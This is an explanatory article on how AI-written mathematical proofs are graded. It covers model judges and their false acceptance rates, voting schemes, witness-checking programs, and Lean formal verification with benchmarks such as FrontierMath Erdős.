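A builder can ask the judge to mark every step of a proof instead of giving one verdict. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well judges do this. It uses 200 responses from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these responses. They counted a step as correct only if it was true and properly supported, and they marked it wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of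 the steps were correct, but only four of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct.

Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 judges. They scored each judge by averaging its success rates on correct and incorrect items, so a judge that accepts everything gets 50%. GPT-5 scored highest, with 87% on single steps and 90% on whole responses. Whole responses are probably easier because one mistake usually spoils several later steps, and the judge needs to catch only one of the wrong steps. When GPT-5 had to name the first wrong step, its score fell to 71%.

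The weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct. Pandit and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's success rates on correct and wrong steps had a mean of 56% and a harmonic mean of 25%, which means it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. A specialised 72-billion-parameter model scored 78% at finding the first error on an older, easier test, but 37% on this one.

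Marking steps separately can cause a judge to reject correct proofs, since a proof passes only if every step does. A judge that accepts 97% of correct steps, independently of one another, will accept a correct nine-step proof, about the average length in *Hard2Verify*, only 76% of the time. When Mahdavi and colleagues tried this rule, the accepted proofs were more often correct, but the judge rejected so many good ones that its overall accuracy fell below that of a single verdict on the whole proof.

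### Plausible proofs that are wrong

Judges do considerably worse on university mathematics when the flawed proofs look convincing. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 888 model-written proofs of problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a student contest. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. In the example above, stopping at *n* = 4 is a fatal error and the word "another" is a recoverable one.

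Experts also wrote down what was wrong with each flawed proof, so Kong and colleagues could check a judge's explanation as well as its verdict. A second model compared the explanation with the experts' analysis, and its assessments agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time. The table shows five of the eleven judges. Its second column gives each model's score when proving undergraduate problems itself.

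| Judge | Own score at proving | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

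Claude Opus 4.8 had a false acceptance rate of 62%, against 27% for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 also rejected a fifth of the valid proofs. Opus had the highest true acceptance rate, so a builder who looked only at that measure would choose it, even though it accepted more flawed proofs than any other judge in the comparison.

The last column is lower still. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with an explanation that missed the real error or misdescribed it. Faulty explanations may not matter much if the judge only supplies a pass or a fail, but they matter more if a setter or solver learns from them, or if a mathematician relies on them to find the error.

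These rates describe a deliberately difficult sample. Kong and colleagues had a smaller model judge each candidate proof several times and kept only the proofs on which its verdicts varied. Judges would presumably do better on an unfiltered set, and models newer than GPT-5.5 may do better on this one. But a hard test mainly needs judges that can grade plausible proofs, so the filtered sample is probably more informative for someone building one. *QEDBench* (2026), which used more than 1,000 hours of human evaluation, also found a systematic gap between judges and experts on proofs at the late undergraduate and early graduate level.

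### Difficulty, the author and the judge

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the reasons judges fail. They had 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, answer 2,347 mathematical problems as well as questions from other fields. Each model then judged responses from all 15 without seeing the reference answer. For each problem, the researchers picked equal numbers of right and wrong responses where they could. They measured a problem's difficulty by the models' average pass rate on it.

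The judges' true acceptance rate, the share of correct responses they accepted, was high on easy problems and much lower on hard ones. Zhou and colleagues link this drop to mistakes the judges made when working through the problems themselves. The false acceptance rate showed no clear trend with difficulty.

The false acceptance rate was much higher for responses written by strong models than for those written by weak ones, presumably because a strong model's wrong answer comes at the end of a mostly sound argument. Correct responses from strong models were only slightly easier to recognise than those from weak ones.

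Judging errors can change the ranking of models if they affect some models more than others. In these experiments, the judges, most of them small and cheap, passed more of the strong models' wrong responses than of the other models'. These errors exaggerate the strong models' lead.

A judge's problem-solving ability also helped, but how much depended on the problem's difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved roughly linearly with solving ability. On easy problems, extra ability made little difference, and on the hardest ones it helped only past a threshold. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o added little for strong authors or for very easy or very hard problems, because neither judge was much use in those cases.

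Zhou and colleagues labelled responses by their final answers, so a response with a bad argument and a right answer counted as correct, and a judge that rejected it counted as wrong. Their findings apply to proofs only by analogy, and Kong and colleagues' results partly fit that analogy. Models that were better at proving were generally better at rejecting flawed proofs, but Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second of the eleven models at proving undergraduate problems and last at rejecting flawed proofs.

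#### When every proof is wrong

A strong judge can accept flawed proofs even when a weaker model wrote them. In a small experiment, Mahdavi and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to generate 48 proofs, 24 for each of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5, thinking at length, accepted seven of them.

The judge therefore graded 41 of the 48 proofs correctly. But all 48 were wrong, including the seven it accepted, so a judge that rejected every proof without reading it would have scored 48 out of 48. As with final answers, precision falls sharply when correct responses are rare, and they are rare on the problems that still distinguish the best models.

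Mahdavi and colleagues tried giving GPT-5 a correct solution and taking the majority of five verdicts, but neither eliminated the problem. The proofs may have been harder to judge than GPT-OSS-120B's ordinary output because they came from methods that produce many attempts and keep the one a model rates highest. Errors that survive this selection are likely to be ones that models overlook.

### What repeated verdicts change

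A judge may return different verdicts on the same proof. Asking it several times and taking a vote may help, depending on where its errors come from.

Let *p* be the chance that the judge accepts a particular proof on a single run. If the runs are independent, a majority of five accepts the proof with probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2+5p^4(1-p)+p^5 .$$

This is smaller than *p* when *p* is below one half and larger when *p* is above one half, so voting makes the judge's more likely verdict on each proof even more likely. The table compares voting with two stricter rules.

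| Chance that one verdict accepts | Majority of five | At least three of four | All of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 31% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 84% | 65% | 6% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 99% | 66% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A false acceptance rate is the average of *p* over the wrong proofs, so it doesn't show how much majority voting will help. Suppose the rate is 15%. If the judge has a 15% chance of accepting each wrong proof, a majority vote of five cuts the rate to 3%. If the judge always accepts the same 15% of wrong proofs and never accepts the others, the rate stays at 15% however many votes the builder collects. Voting can also make errors more likely. If the judge has a 70% chance of accepting a particular wrong proof, a majority vote of five raises that chance to 84%.

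GPT-5's seven acceptances look much more like the second situation. If each of the 48 proofs had the same independent chance of about 15% of being falsely accepted on each vote, five votes would have left one or two false acceptances.

The olympiad study allows a more direct comparison. Ospanov and colleagues tested each judge using a single mark, then using the most frequent of 16 marks. The table gives the average difference between the judge's mark and the experts', in points out of 7. A positive number means the judge was too generous. All judges had the reference solution and the marking scheme.

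| Judge | One mark | Most frequent of 16 | After arguing for every mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.35 | +1.38 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.73 | +1.81 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +2.24 | +2.15 | +0.20 |

Using sixteen votes hardly changed the bias. Agreement with the experts rose by about 5% on average, and the main benefit was more stable marks. The models were set to answer with very little randomness, so there was little variation to remove.

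The last column shows results for a method in which the model first writes a justification for each mark from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly rates how fair those justifications are, giving more ratings to the marks that look promising or that it has examined least. This method raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63, while voting left it at 0.45. The best result, 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was still below the experts' 0.76.

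When Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the scores of several judge models to select the best of eight proofs, the group generally did no better than its best member, even though different models need not make the same mistakes and their errors might therefore cancel.

#### Demanding unanimity

Kong and colleagues use a stricter rule to score proofs for *AdvancedMathBench*. Their judge is a 35-billion-parameter model trained on about 2,000 expert annotations and about 1,200 repaired proofs. They run it eight times on each proof and fail the proof if any run rejects it, because a subtle error may be detected in only a few runs.

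The rule works well against flaws that the judge sometimes detects, but extra passes don't help with flaws it never detects. The rule can also reject many valid proofs. According to the table, a valid proof that each pass accepts with 95% probability survives all eight only 66% of the time. The rule therefore needs a judge that rarely rejects valid proofs in any single pass, which is one reason Kong and colleagues added the repaired proofs to the training data as positive examples. On a held-out set, the whole pipeline scored 82.1 on a measure that combines the two kinds of success, well ahead of GPT-5.5.

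### Where judges do well

Several benchmark developers nevertheless report that cheap judges agree with people about nine times in ten. *TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026), for example, asks models to prove 300 statements from recent papers in theoretical computer science. Its judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash, receives the statement, its context, the published proof and the candidate proof. It gives four verdicts, and the candidate passes if at least three are favourable.

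This judge was right on more than 90% of 100 proofs that experts had labelled, half of them correct. It could have made up to nine mistakes, and if all nine were acceptances of incorrect proofs, the false acceptance rate would be 18% (9 of 50). The accuracy figure alone therefore doesn't show whether the judge is safe on problems that few models solve. Paparas and colleagues also used an automatic method to improve the prompt on this labelling task, and they do not make clear whether they measured accuracy on separate proofs, so accuracy on new proofs may be somewhat lower.

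In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) also gave judges a correct proof and the human graders' rubric. On 200 olympiad proofs, three cheap open models agreed with the human pass-or-fail decisions about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at up to a hundredth of the cost. Grayzel found no statistically significant difference in agreement, though a gap of a few percentage points could easily go undetected with only 200 proofs.

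Petrov and colleagues made grading easier by choosing problems with known final answers. GPT-OSS-120B first checks the answer, then whether each step of the argument has adequate support. They compared its verdicts on 200 responses with those of GPT-5.4 and examined the 17 disagreements by hand. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong in 13 of them, which gives an accuracy of 93.5% on the 200 responses. In ten of those 13 cases, it accepted a proof that left out an important step. As in the audit of Omni-MATH, errors that both judges made would go undetected, so 93.5% is probably a little too high. Grading the whole benchmark with GPT-5.4 would have cost about $4,800, while GPT-OSS-120B graded it in under an hour on computers the team already had.

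A small judge can be much less accurate on proofs unlike those it was trained on. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of labelled proofs, graded proofs from that corpus correctly 84% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 71.5% on Petrov and colleagues' responses, which came from stronger models and harder problems.

High agreement can also come from features that have little to do with correctness. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule for the Open Proof Corpus that rejects any proof whose problem contains the word "triangle", accepts any other whose text contains a row of three dashes, and rejects the rest. It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The models that wrote the proofs had trouble with geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, often separated sections with dashes. A judge that relied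 on the dashes would favour those models' proofs whether or not they were sound. The corpus also can't show whether a judge is more than 90.4% accurate, because that is the estimated accuracy of its human graders.

#### Judging another model's proof

Paparas and colleagues found that a model judges its own proofs poorly. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one of its own proofs, its repeated verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so more verdicts could rarely separate its correct proofs from its incorrect ones. It was much better at making this distinction for another model's proofs.

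They used this in a system that writes one proof of each statement with Gemini 3.1 Pro and another with Gemini 3.7 Flash. One model criticises the other's proof eight times, and if at most half of the verdicts are favourable, the system submits the critic's proof instead. On their own, the two models solved 162 and 165 of the 300 tasks. At least one of the two proofs was correct on 217 tasks, and exactly one was correct on 107. The system chose the correct proof on 103 of those 107.

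That result is impressive, although it relies on the benchmark's own judge to determine which proofs counted as correct. The system also had to choose between two proofs, and it submitted one even on the 83 tasks where both were wrong. A grader that has to label a proof has no second proof to compare it with.

#### Finer scores

The gains from finer scoring also concern choices. A judge that gives marks from 1 to 5 often gives two solutions the same mark even though it leans towards one of them. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, recover that preference from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible mark. If *p*(*g*) is the probability of mark *g*, the score is

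$$\sum_g g\,p(g).$$

Suppose the judge gives one solution a 5 with probability 60% and a 4 with probability 40%, and another a 5 with probability 90% and a 4 with probability 10%. Ordinary marking awards both a 5, but their probability-weighted averages are 4.6 and 4.9.

Kwok and colleagues tested this on pairs of successful and unsuccessful attempts at programming tasks. Ordinary marking left 27% of the pairs tied, while the averaged scores left none. Going from the coarsest scale to one with 20 levels raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 verdicts instead of one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%, and combining three separate criteria reached 78.3%. They note that repetition reduces the random variation in a score but not its bias, and that the gains diminish because the remaining errors on hard examples are correlated.

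Breaking a tie can also produce a mistake. On one pair of attempts judged 100 times, ordinary marking ranked the successful attempt higher 12 times and tied 88 times. The 20-level average ranked the successful attempt higher 77 times and the failed one higher 23 times.

The benefit of a finer scale is less certain for proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues compared a seven-point scale with a plain verdict for picking the best of several proofs, averaging 32 judgements per proof, and found no consistent advantage for the seven-point scale. The finer scale was better at finding the least bad proof when all of them were wrong. This helps a system that must submit something, but it doesn't justify marking the proof correct.

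## Certifying solutions by program or formal proof

Judges make mistakes on long proofs, so some test builders instead ask for a witness that a program can check exactly. The most useful problems of this kind have witnesses that are hard to find but quick to check.

### A witness and its check

One problem is to colour each of the ten lines joining five points red or blue so that no three of the points form a triangle with all its sides the same colour. One solution places the points at the corners of a regular pentagon, with the five sides red and the five diagonals blue.

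A checking program receives the colouring as a list of pairs of points, each with a colour. It checks that the list contains every pair exactly once and uses only the two colours. It then goes through the ten possible triangles and rejects the colouring if any has three sides of the same colour. We can follow this check by hand. Three neighbouring corners form a triangle with two sides of the pentagon and one diagonal, and any other three corners form a triangle with one side and two diagonals. Every triangle has both colours, so the program accepts the colouring.

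Finding a witness soon becomes harder than testing one. The lines joining 17 points can be coloured red or blue so that no four points have all six of their connecting lines in one colour. In a colouring that Robert Greenwood and Andrew Gleason published in 1955, the points are numbered from 0 to 16, and a line is red if its two numbers differ by 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 13, 15 or 16, and blue otherwise. A program can test this colouring in a fraction of a second by examining all 2,380 sets of four points. But the 136 lines have 2¹³⁶ possible colourings, far too many to search one by one.

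This kind of check can confirm that a solution exists, but not that none exists. With six points, every red and blue colouring of the lines between them contains a one-coloured triangle. Pick any point. Five lines leave it, so at least three have the same colour, say red. If a red line joins any two of the three points at their other ends, it completes a red triangle. Otherwise, those three points form a blue triangle. A test that asked for a six-point colouring without a one-coloured triangle would therefore have no solution, and its program would correctly reject every colouring submitted. It would also reject a proof that the task is impossible, because the proof contains no such colouring.

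### Checkers for olympiad constructions

*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics. Half ask only for a proof, which a judge marks under a rubric. The other half ask for a proof and a witness in a fixed format, and a Python program written for each problem checks the witness.

They illustrate the idea with the last problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112. For a grid whose side *n* is a perfect square, the minimum is *n* + 2√*n* − 3, so a 25 by 25 grid needs 32 tiles. A program can easily check an arrangement of 32 tiles on the smaller grid. This certifies that 32 tiles are enough, but not that 31 are too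 few, and it provides little evidence about the larger grid. Establishing the minimum for either grid requires a proof, which the judge still has to mark.

The checking programs may be wrong too, so Zhang and colleagues audit them. An expert first decides what object to ask for and supplies an example, the reference witness. A language model drafts the instructions and puts the witness into the required format, and people check that the task still matches the original problem. Once the checking program exists, a model-assisted audit compares the problem, the instructions, the witness and the code for differences in meaning. The program must then accept the reference witness, submitted exactly as a solver would submit it. Finally, a person inspects the program.

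Running a checker on the reference witness reveals whether the checker is too strict or misreads the format, but not whether it is too lenient, since a program that accepted everything would also pass. ComBench relies on the audit and the human inspection to find lenient checkers. A builder can also test for leniency directly by damaging a correct witness. For instance, if we recolour one side of the pentagon blue, that side forms a blue triangle with the opposite corner, so a checker that still accepts the colouring is broken.

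On the problems with witnesses, the judge gave GPT-5.5's proofs 72.3% of the marks, and 75% of its witnesses passed. If a witness fails, the scoring rule lowers a high proof mark but leaves a low one unchanged. This reduced GPT-5.5's score to 68.4%. When Zhang and colleagues read highly marked proofs whose witnesses had failed the exact check, they often found a gap that the judge had missed: the proof asserted that an object existed without fully specifying it.

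A mathematically correct witness still fails if it is in the wrong format. SU-01, a smaller model, lost marks mainly through formatting errors and not following instructions. Doing well on witnesses also doesn't imply doing well on proofs. Kimi K2.6 matched GPT-5.5's pass rate on witnesses but scored 43.5% against GPT-5.5's 62.4% on the problems that asked only for a proof.

### Checkers for unsolved problems

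A witness checker works without a reference answer, so it can grade attempts at a problem that nobody has solved. FrontierMath: Open Problems, which had grown to 50 problems by the end of July 2026, uses such checkers. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, every problem has a custom checking program. Some programs only substitute integers into an equation, while others run specialised mathematical software.

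One of the problems asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668 × 668 table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. 668 had long been the smallest order for which nobody knew whether such a matrix exists. A program can test a candidate by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about 149 million entry comparisons and is something a laptop can easily do. In August 2026, Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude.

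#### When passing the check is only evidence

The checks are less conclusive for some problems in the set, which require a method that works for every whole number *n*. A program can't test infinitely many cases, so the solver submits an algorithm, and the program runs it on a challenge set of large values of *n* for which no construction is known. Epoch AI regards success on the challenge set as strong evidence of a general solution. This is much stronger evidence than the three small cases that the false formula for the permutation sum happened to match, because nobody can look up or search for the answers. But the algorithm could still fail for some other *n*.

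HorizonMath, a set of 101 mostly unsolved problems, relies on numerical evidence for some of its tasks. The tasks include finding new constructions, improving known records, and finding closed forms, which are exact formulas for numbers that mathematicians can so far only approximate. In a solved example, Leonhard Euler showed that the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which is about 1.644934, is exactly π²/6. For an unsolved case, a program evaluates the proposed formula and compares the result with a reference value computed to high precision.

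Comparing digits doesn't show whether a response is a formula. A response that gave 1.644934… to enough digits would match but explain nothing. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that HorizonMath therefore has a judge reject answers that hard-code a constant or find the number by a numerical method. This judge can only turn acceptances into rejections, unlike one that reviews answers rejected by rules. If it is lenient, hard-coded or numerically computed answers with the right digits pass.

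A genuine formula can also match by coincidence. The number

$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$$

falls short of the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth. A program that compared 20 significant digits would treat the two as equal, although mathematicians have proved that they are not.

A numerical match is stronger evidence for a short formula than for a long one. Suppose formulas are strings written in an alphabet of 20 symbols. There are about 10¹³ strings of ten symbols, so the chance that any of them matches a given 20-digit number by accident is roughly one in ten million. There are more than 10²⁰ strings of 16 symbols, so we should expect accidental matches at that length. A short formula that matches 20 digits is therefore almost certainly right, but a long one found by searching may not be. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*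 (2026), which introduced HorizonMath, describes accepted closed forms as strong conjectures until somebody proves them, and still relies on experts to check the results. The program reduces the experts' work by filtering out most wrong answers.

#### Missed solutions and impossible tasks

Epoch AI tests its checking programs on solved variants of the open problems and reviews the code. Even so, it removed two problems on 31 July 2026 because their programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find a surface with a high number of singular points, and the other was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be undone by letting the string pass through itself once. A program's builders may overlook such a fault for a long time, because everyone expects submissions to an open problem to fail.

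Epoch AI roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of its open problems cannot be solved as posed, either because the required object doesn't exist or because it is too large to check. In September it removed another problem because it had lost confidence that a small enough counterexample existed.

The share of impossible problems among those still unsolved grows as models improve, just as the share of invalid pairs does among unsolved problems with stored answers. Suppose 10 of 50 problems are impossible. Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it, so after 30 solutions, half of the remaining 20 would be impossible. Epoch AI does not publish percentage scores for this set, which avoids the worst misreading, but a long run without new solutions would still be hard to interpret.

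A larger limitation is that most open problems are about whether a statement is true for all numbers, graphs or spaces, so the answer is a proof rather than an object. Problems whose answer is an object come mostly from combinatorics and number theory, and Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be unusually good at this kind of problem.

### How a formal proof works

A formal proof extends exact checking to general statements. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, and Lean is the system mathematicians use most.

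A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. Here is the earlier claim that 6 divides *n*³ − *n*, with the proof left out:

```
theorem six_divides (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n^3 - n := by
  sorry
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and introduces *n* as a natural number. The statement comes after the second colon, and the vertical bar in it means "divides". The proof belongs after `:= by`. The word `sorry` marks a gap in the proof, and Lean displays a warning that the theorem is still unproved. A person or a model fills the gap by writing instructions that Lean expands into a complete chain of logical steps.

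A central program called the *kernel* then checks every step of that chain. It applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof or whether they understood it. This is the main advantage over a judge, which may accept a flawed proof because it is fluently argued.

Most proofs build on earlier results. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains what Hales puts at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code. A proof can use any of these theorems without proving them again, much as a paper cites a textbook.

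Formal proof can also certify either side of a claim, whereas witness checking can certify only one. For example, Lean can check a proof that every red-blue colouring of the lines joining six points contains a one-coloured triangle. A builder can therefore ask a solver to prove a conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task.

### What Comparator guarantees

A builder who receives a Lean file from a model must check that it proves the right theorem in an acceptable way. Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, automates this check. It takes the builder's trusted copy of the statement and the solver's submission, and guarantees three things about any submission it accepts.

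- The submission proves exactly the trusted statement, and every definition that the statement relies on is the same as in the trusted copy.
- The proof uses only the permitted axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. FrontierMath Erdős allows Lean's three standard ones and no others.
- The kernel has accepted the whole proof in a fresh run, without relying on anything computed on the solver's side.

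The builder still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment it runs in. These are the same for every problem, so a flaw in any of them matters for all problems, but many people are also looking for such flaws. Open Problems, by contrast, needs a separate program for each task.

That trust is well founded, but kernels can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that could have made even Comparator accept a proof of a false statement (Lean, 2026). Other groups have written independent kernels, and Lean's developers use disagreements between them to find bugs that no single kernel would reveal. A builder with a lot at stake can also check each proof with more than one kernel.

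### FrontierMath Erdős

The 68 tasks in FrontierMath Erdős are Lean statements of this kind. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 still open. He looked for problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. To score, a model must submit a proof or disproof that Comparator accepts.

Some problems had to be restated to fit this format. One asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark states three conjectures, one for each value. A proof that the answer is 6 would settle all three. Although the benchmark accepts either a proof or a disproof, a task could in principle be impossible, because some statements can't be settled either way from Lean's axioms.

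In the first round, each model had one attempt at every task within the $300 budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two and scored 3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 all scored 0%. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but Adamczewski and Bloom later worked out that this had cost $405 at the model's actual prices, so they didn't count it.

They then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts it solved five of the 68 tasks.

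| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or roughly $44,000 per solved problem. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. Only Astra had the extra attempts, so they are a poor basis for comparing models, but they show that the 3% depends on the budget and on luck. A single attempt would usually have missed problems 548 and 571.

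Problem 74 is an example of what witness checking would miss. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that some infinite graphs need infinitely many colours even though every finite part is nearly two-colourable. Astra proved that, under a strict enough reading of "nearly", no such graph exists and three colours always suffice. There was no graph to submit, and no program could have tested an infinite one.

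Certification can make mathematicians sure of a result well before they fully understand it, as Problem 1 shows. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the property that every selection from them has a different sum. Erdős asked in 1931 whether a set of *n* whole numbers with this property must contain a number at least as large as some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra's disproof shows that it need not, however small the fraction. Bloom found it more natural to rethink the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and writes that mathematicians have not yet properly digested the five solutions.

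A score of 0% is harder to interpret because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean, which earns no credit. The scores are therefore a lower limit on the models' mathematical ability. Epoch AI gives this as one reason for using custom programs in Open Problems, where it wanted to measure mathematics separately from formalisation.

### The cost of a faithful statement

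The kernel can establish that a proof proves its statement, but not that the statement is the one the builder intended. A single misread symbol can make the two differ. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is different from *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample, but Lean still accepts the false statement as well-formed.

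A mistake like this would be harmless in a test that accepts only proofs, since nobody could prove the statement, though the task would look extremely hard. In a test that also accepts disproofs, a model could earn an easy point by refuting the misstated theorem in one line, and Comparator would rightly accept the refutation.

Ordinary mathematical words may also have several formal readings. In an earlier project, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of these as unambiguously settled. The answer to Problem 741 depends on how "density" is defined. The system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the question is still open under a third.

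Fifty of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős come from Formal Conjectures, a public collection maintained by Google DeepMind. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) notes that this collection includes solved problems as well as open ones. An AI system wrote the other 18 statements for the benchmark, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI describes these 18 as fairly simple, but says its staff are not Lean experts. It was seeking further expert review when it released the set.

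Reading a statement is manageable when it uses only definitions from Mathlib, which experts have checked. Other statements need definitions that Mathlib lacks. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. Somebody has to read those lines before accepting a proof of the statement as a proof of the conjecture.

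The classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom Math formalised in October 2026, is a more extreme case. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The formal version is 43.1 million lines long, according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The kernel checks every line, but a person still has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly. As of November, Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

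Buzzard considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the list would probably be missing a group, and the theorem would be false and unprovable. This is a good argument against that kind of mistake, but a weaker one against a definition that is too broad, because a list that admits too much is easier to prove complete.

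#### When the library lacks a result

A short proof can become far longer when formalized if the library lacks results it depends on. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument used a deep theorem that was not in Mathlib. The paper could cite that theorem in a sentence, while the Lean version had to include a full proof of it.

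Writing such code takes much less work with AI. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Individual mathematicians benefit too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes using AI to verify research papers in Lean and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model.

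Running the check can be difficult at this scale. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the Fermat proof, Buzzard's machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most benchmark problems don't pose this difficulty, but a builder who promises that anyone can reproduce the labels should measure how large the proofs get.

A model can now produce definitions faster than experts can check them, so later work may build on mistaken ones. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that a hasty effort would probably do lasting damage.

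### What the code covers in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code.

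The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The changes ranged from repairing proofs and correcting statements to updating a citation. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably be found.

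None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but this is weak evidence for the reliability of formal proofs. All three withdrawals trace back to a single error, and 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so an error occurring at random would more likely than not have been in one of those. A better reason to trust a formal proof is that Lean's kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, and a proof that depends on a wrong sign contains such a step.

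That protection covers only what the code states. Of the 290 theorems in the release that come with code, Xena counts about 38, or 13%, whose code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement. Still, the kernel has checked only the corollary, so readers have to rely on the written argument for the full conjecture.

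Anyone using these results as labels therefore has to look at each manuscript separately, compare the formal statement with the theorem in the paper, and then make sure the proof has really been checked. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives guidelines for the last step: the whole project must compile without errors, the compiled files must include the one with the main theorem, and the proof must use only the standard axioms. In November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet done these checks systematically for the release, although there was no particular reason to expect them to fail.

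## What certification would require in the sciences

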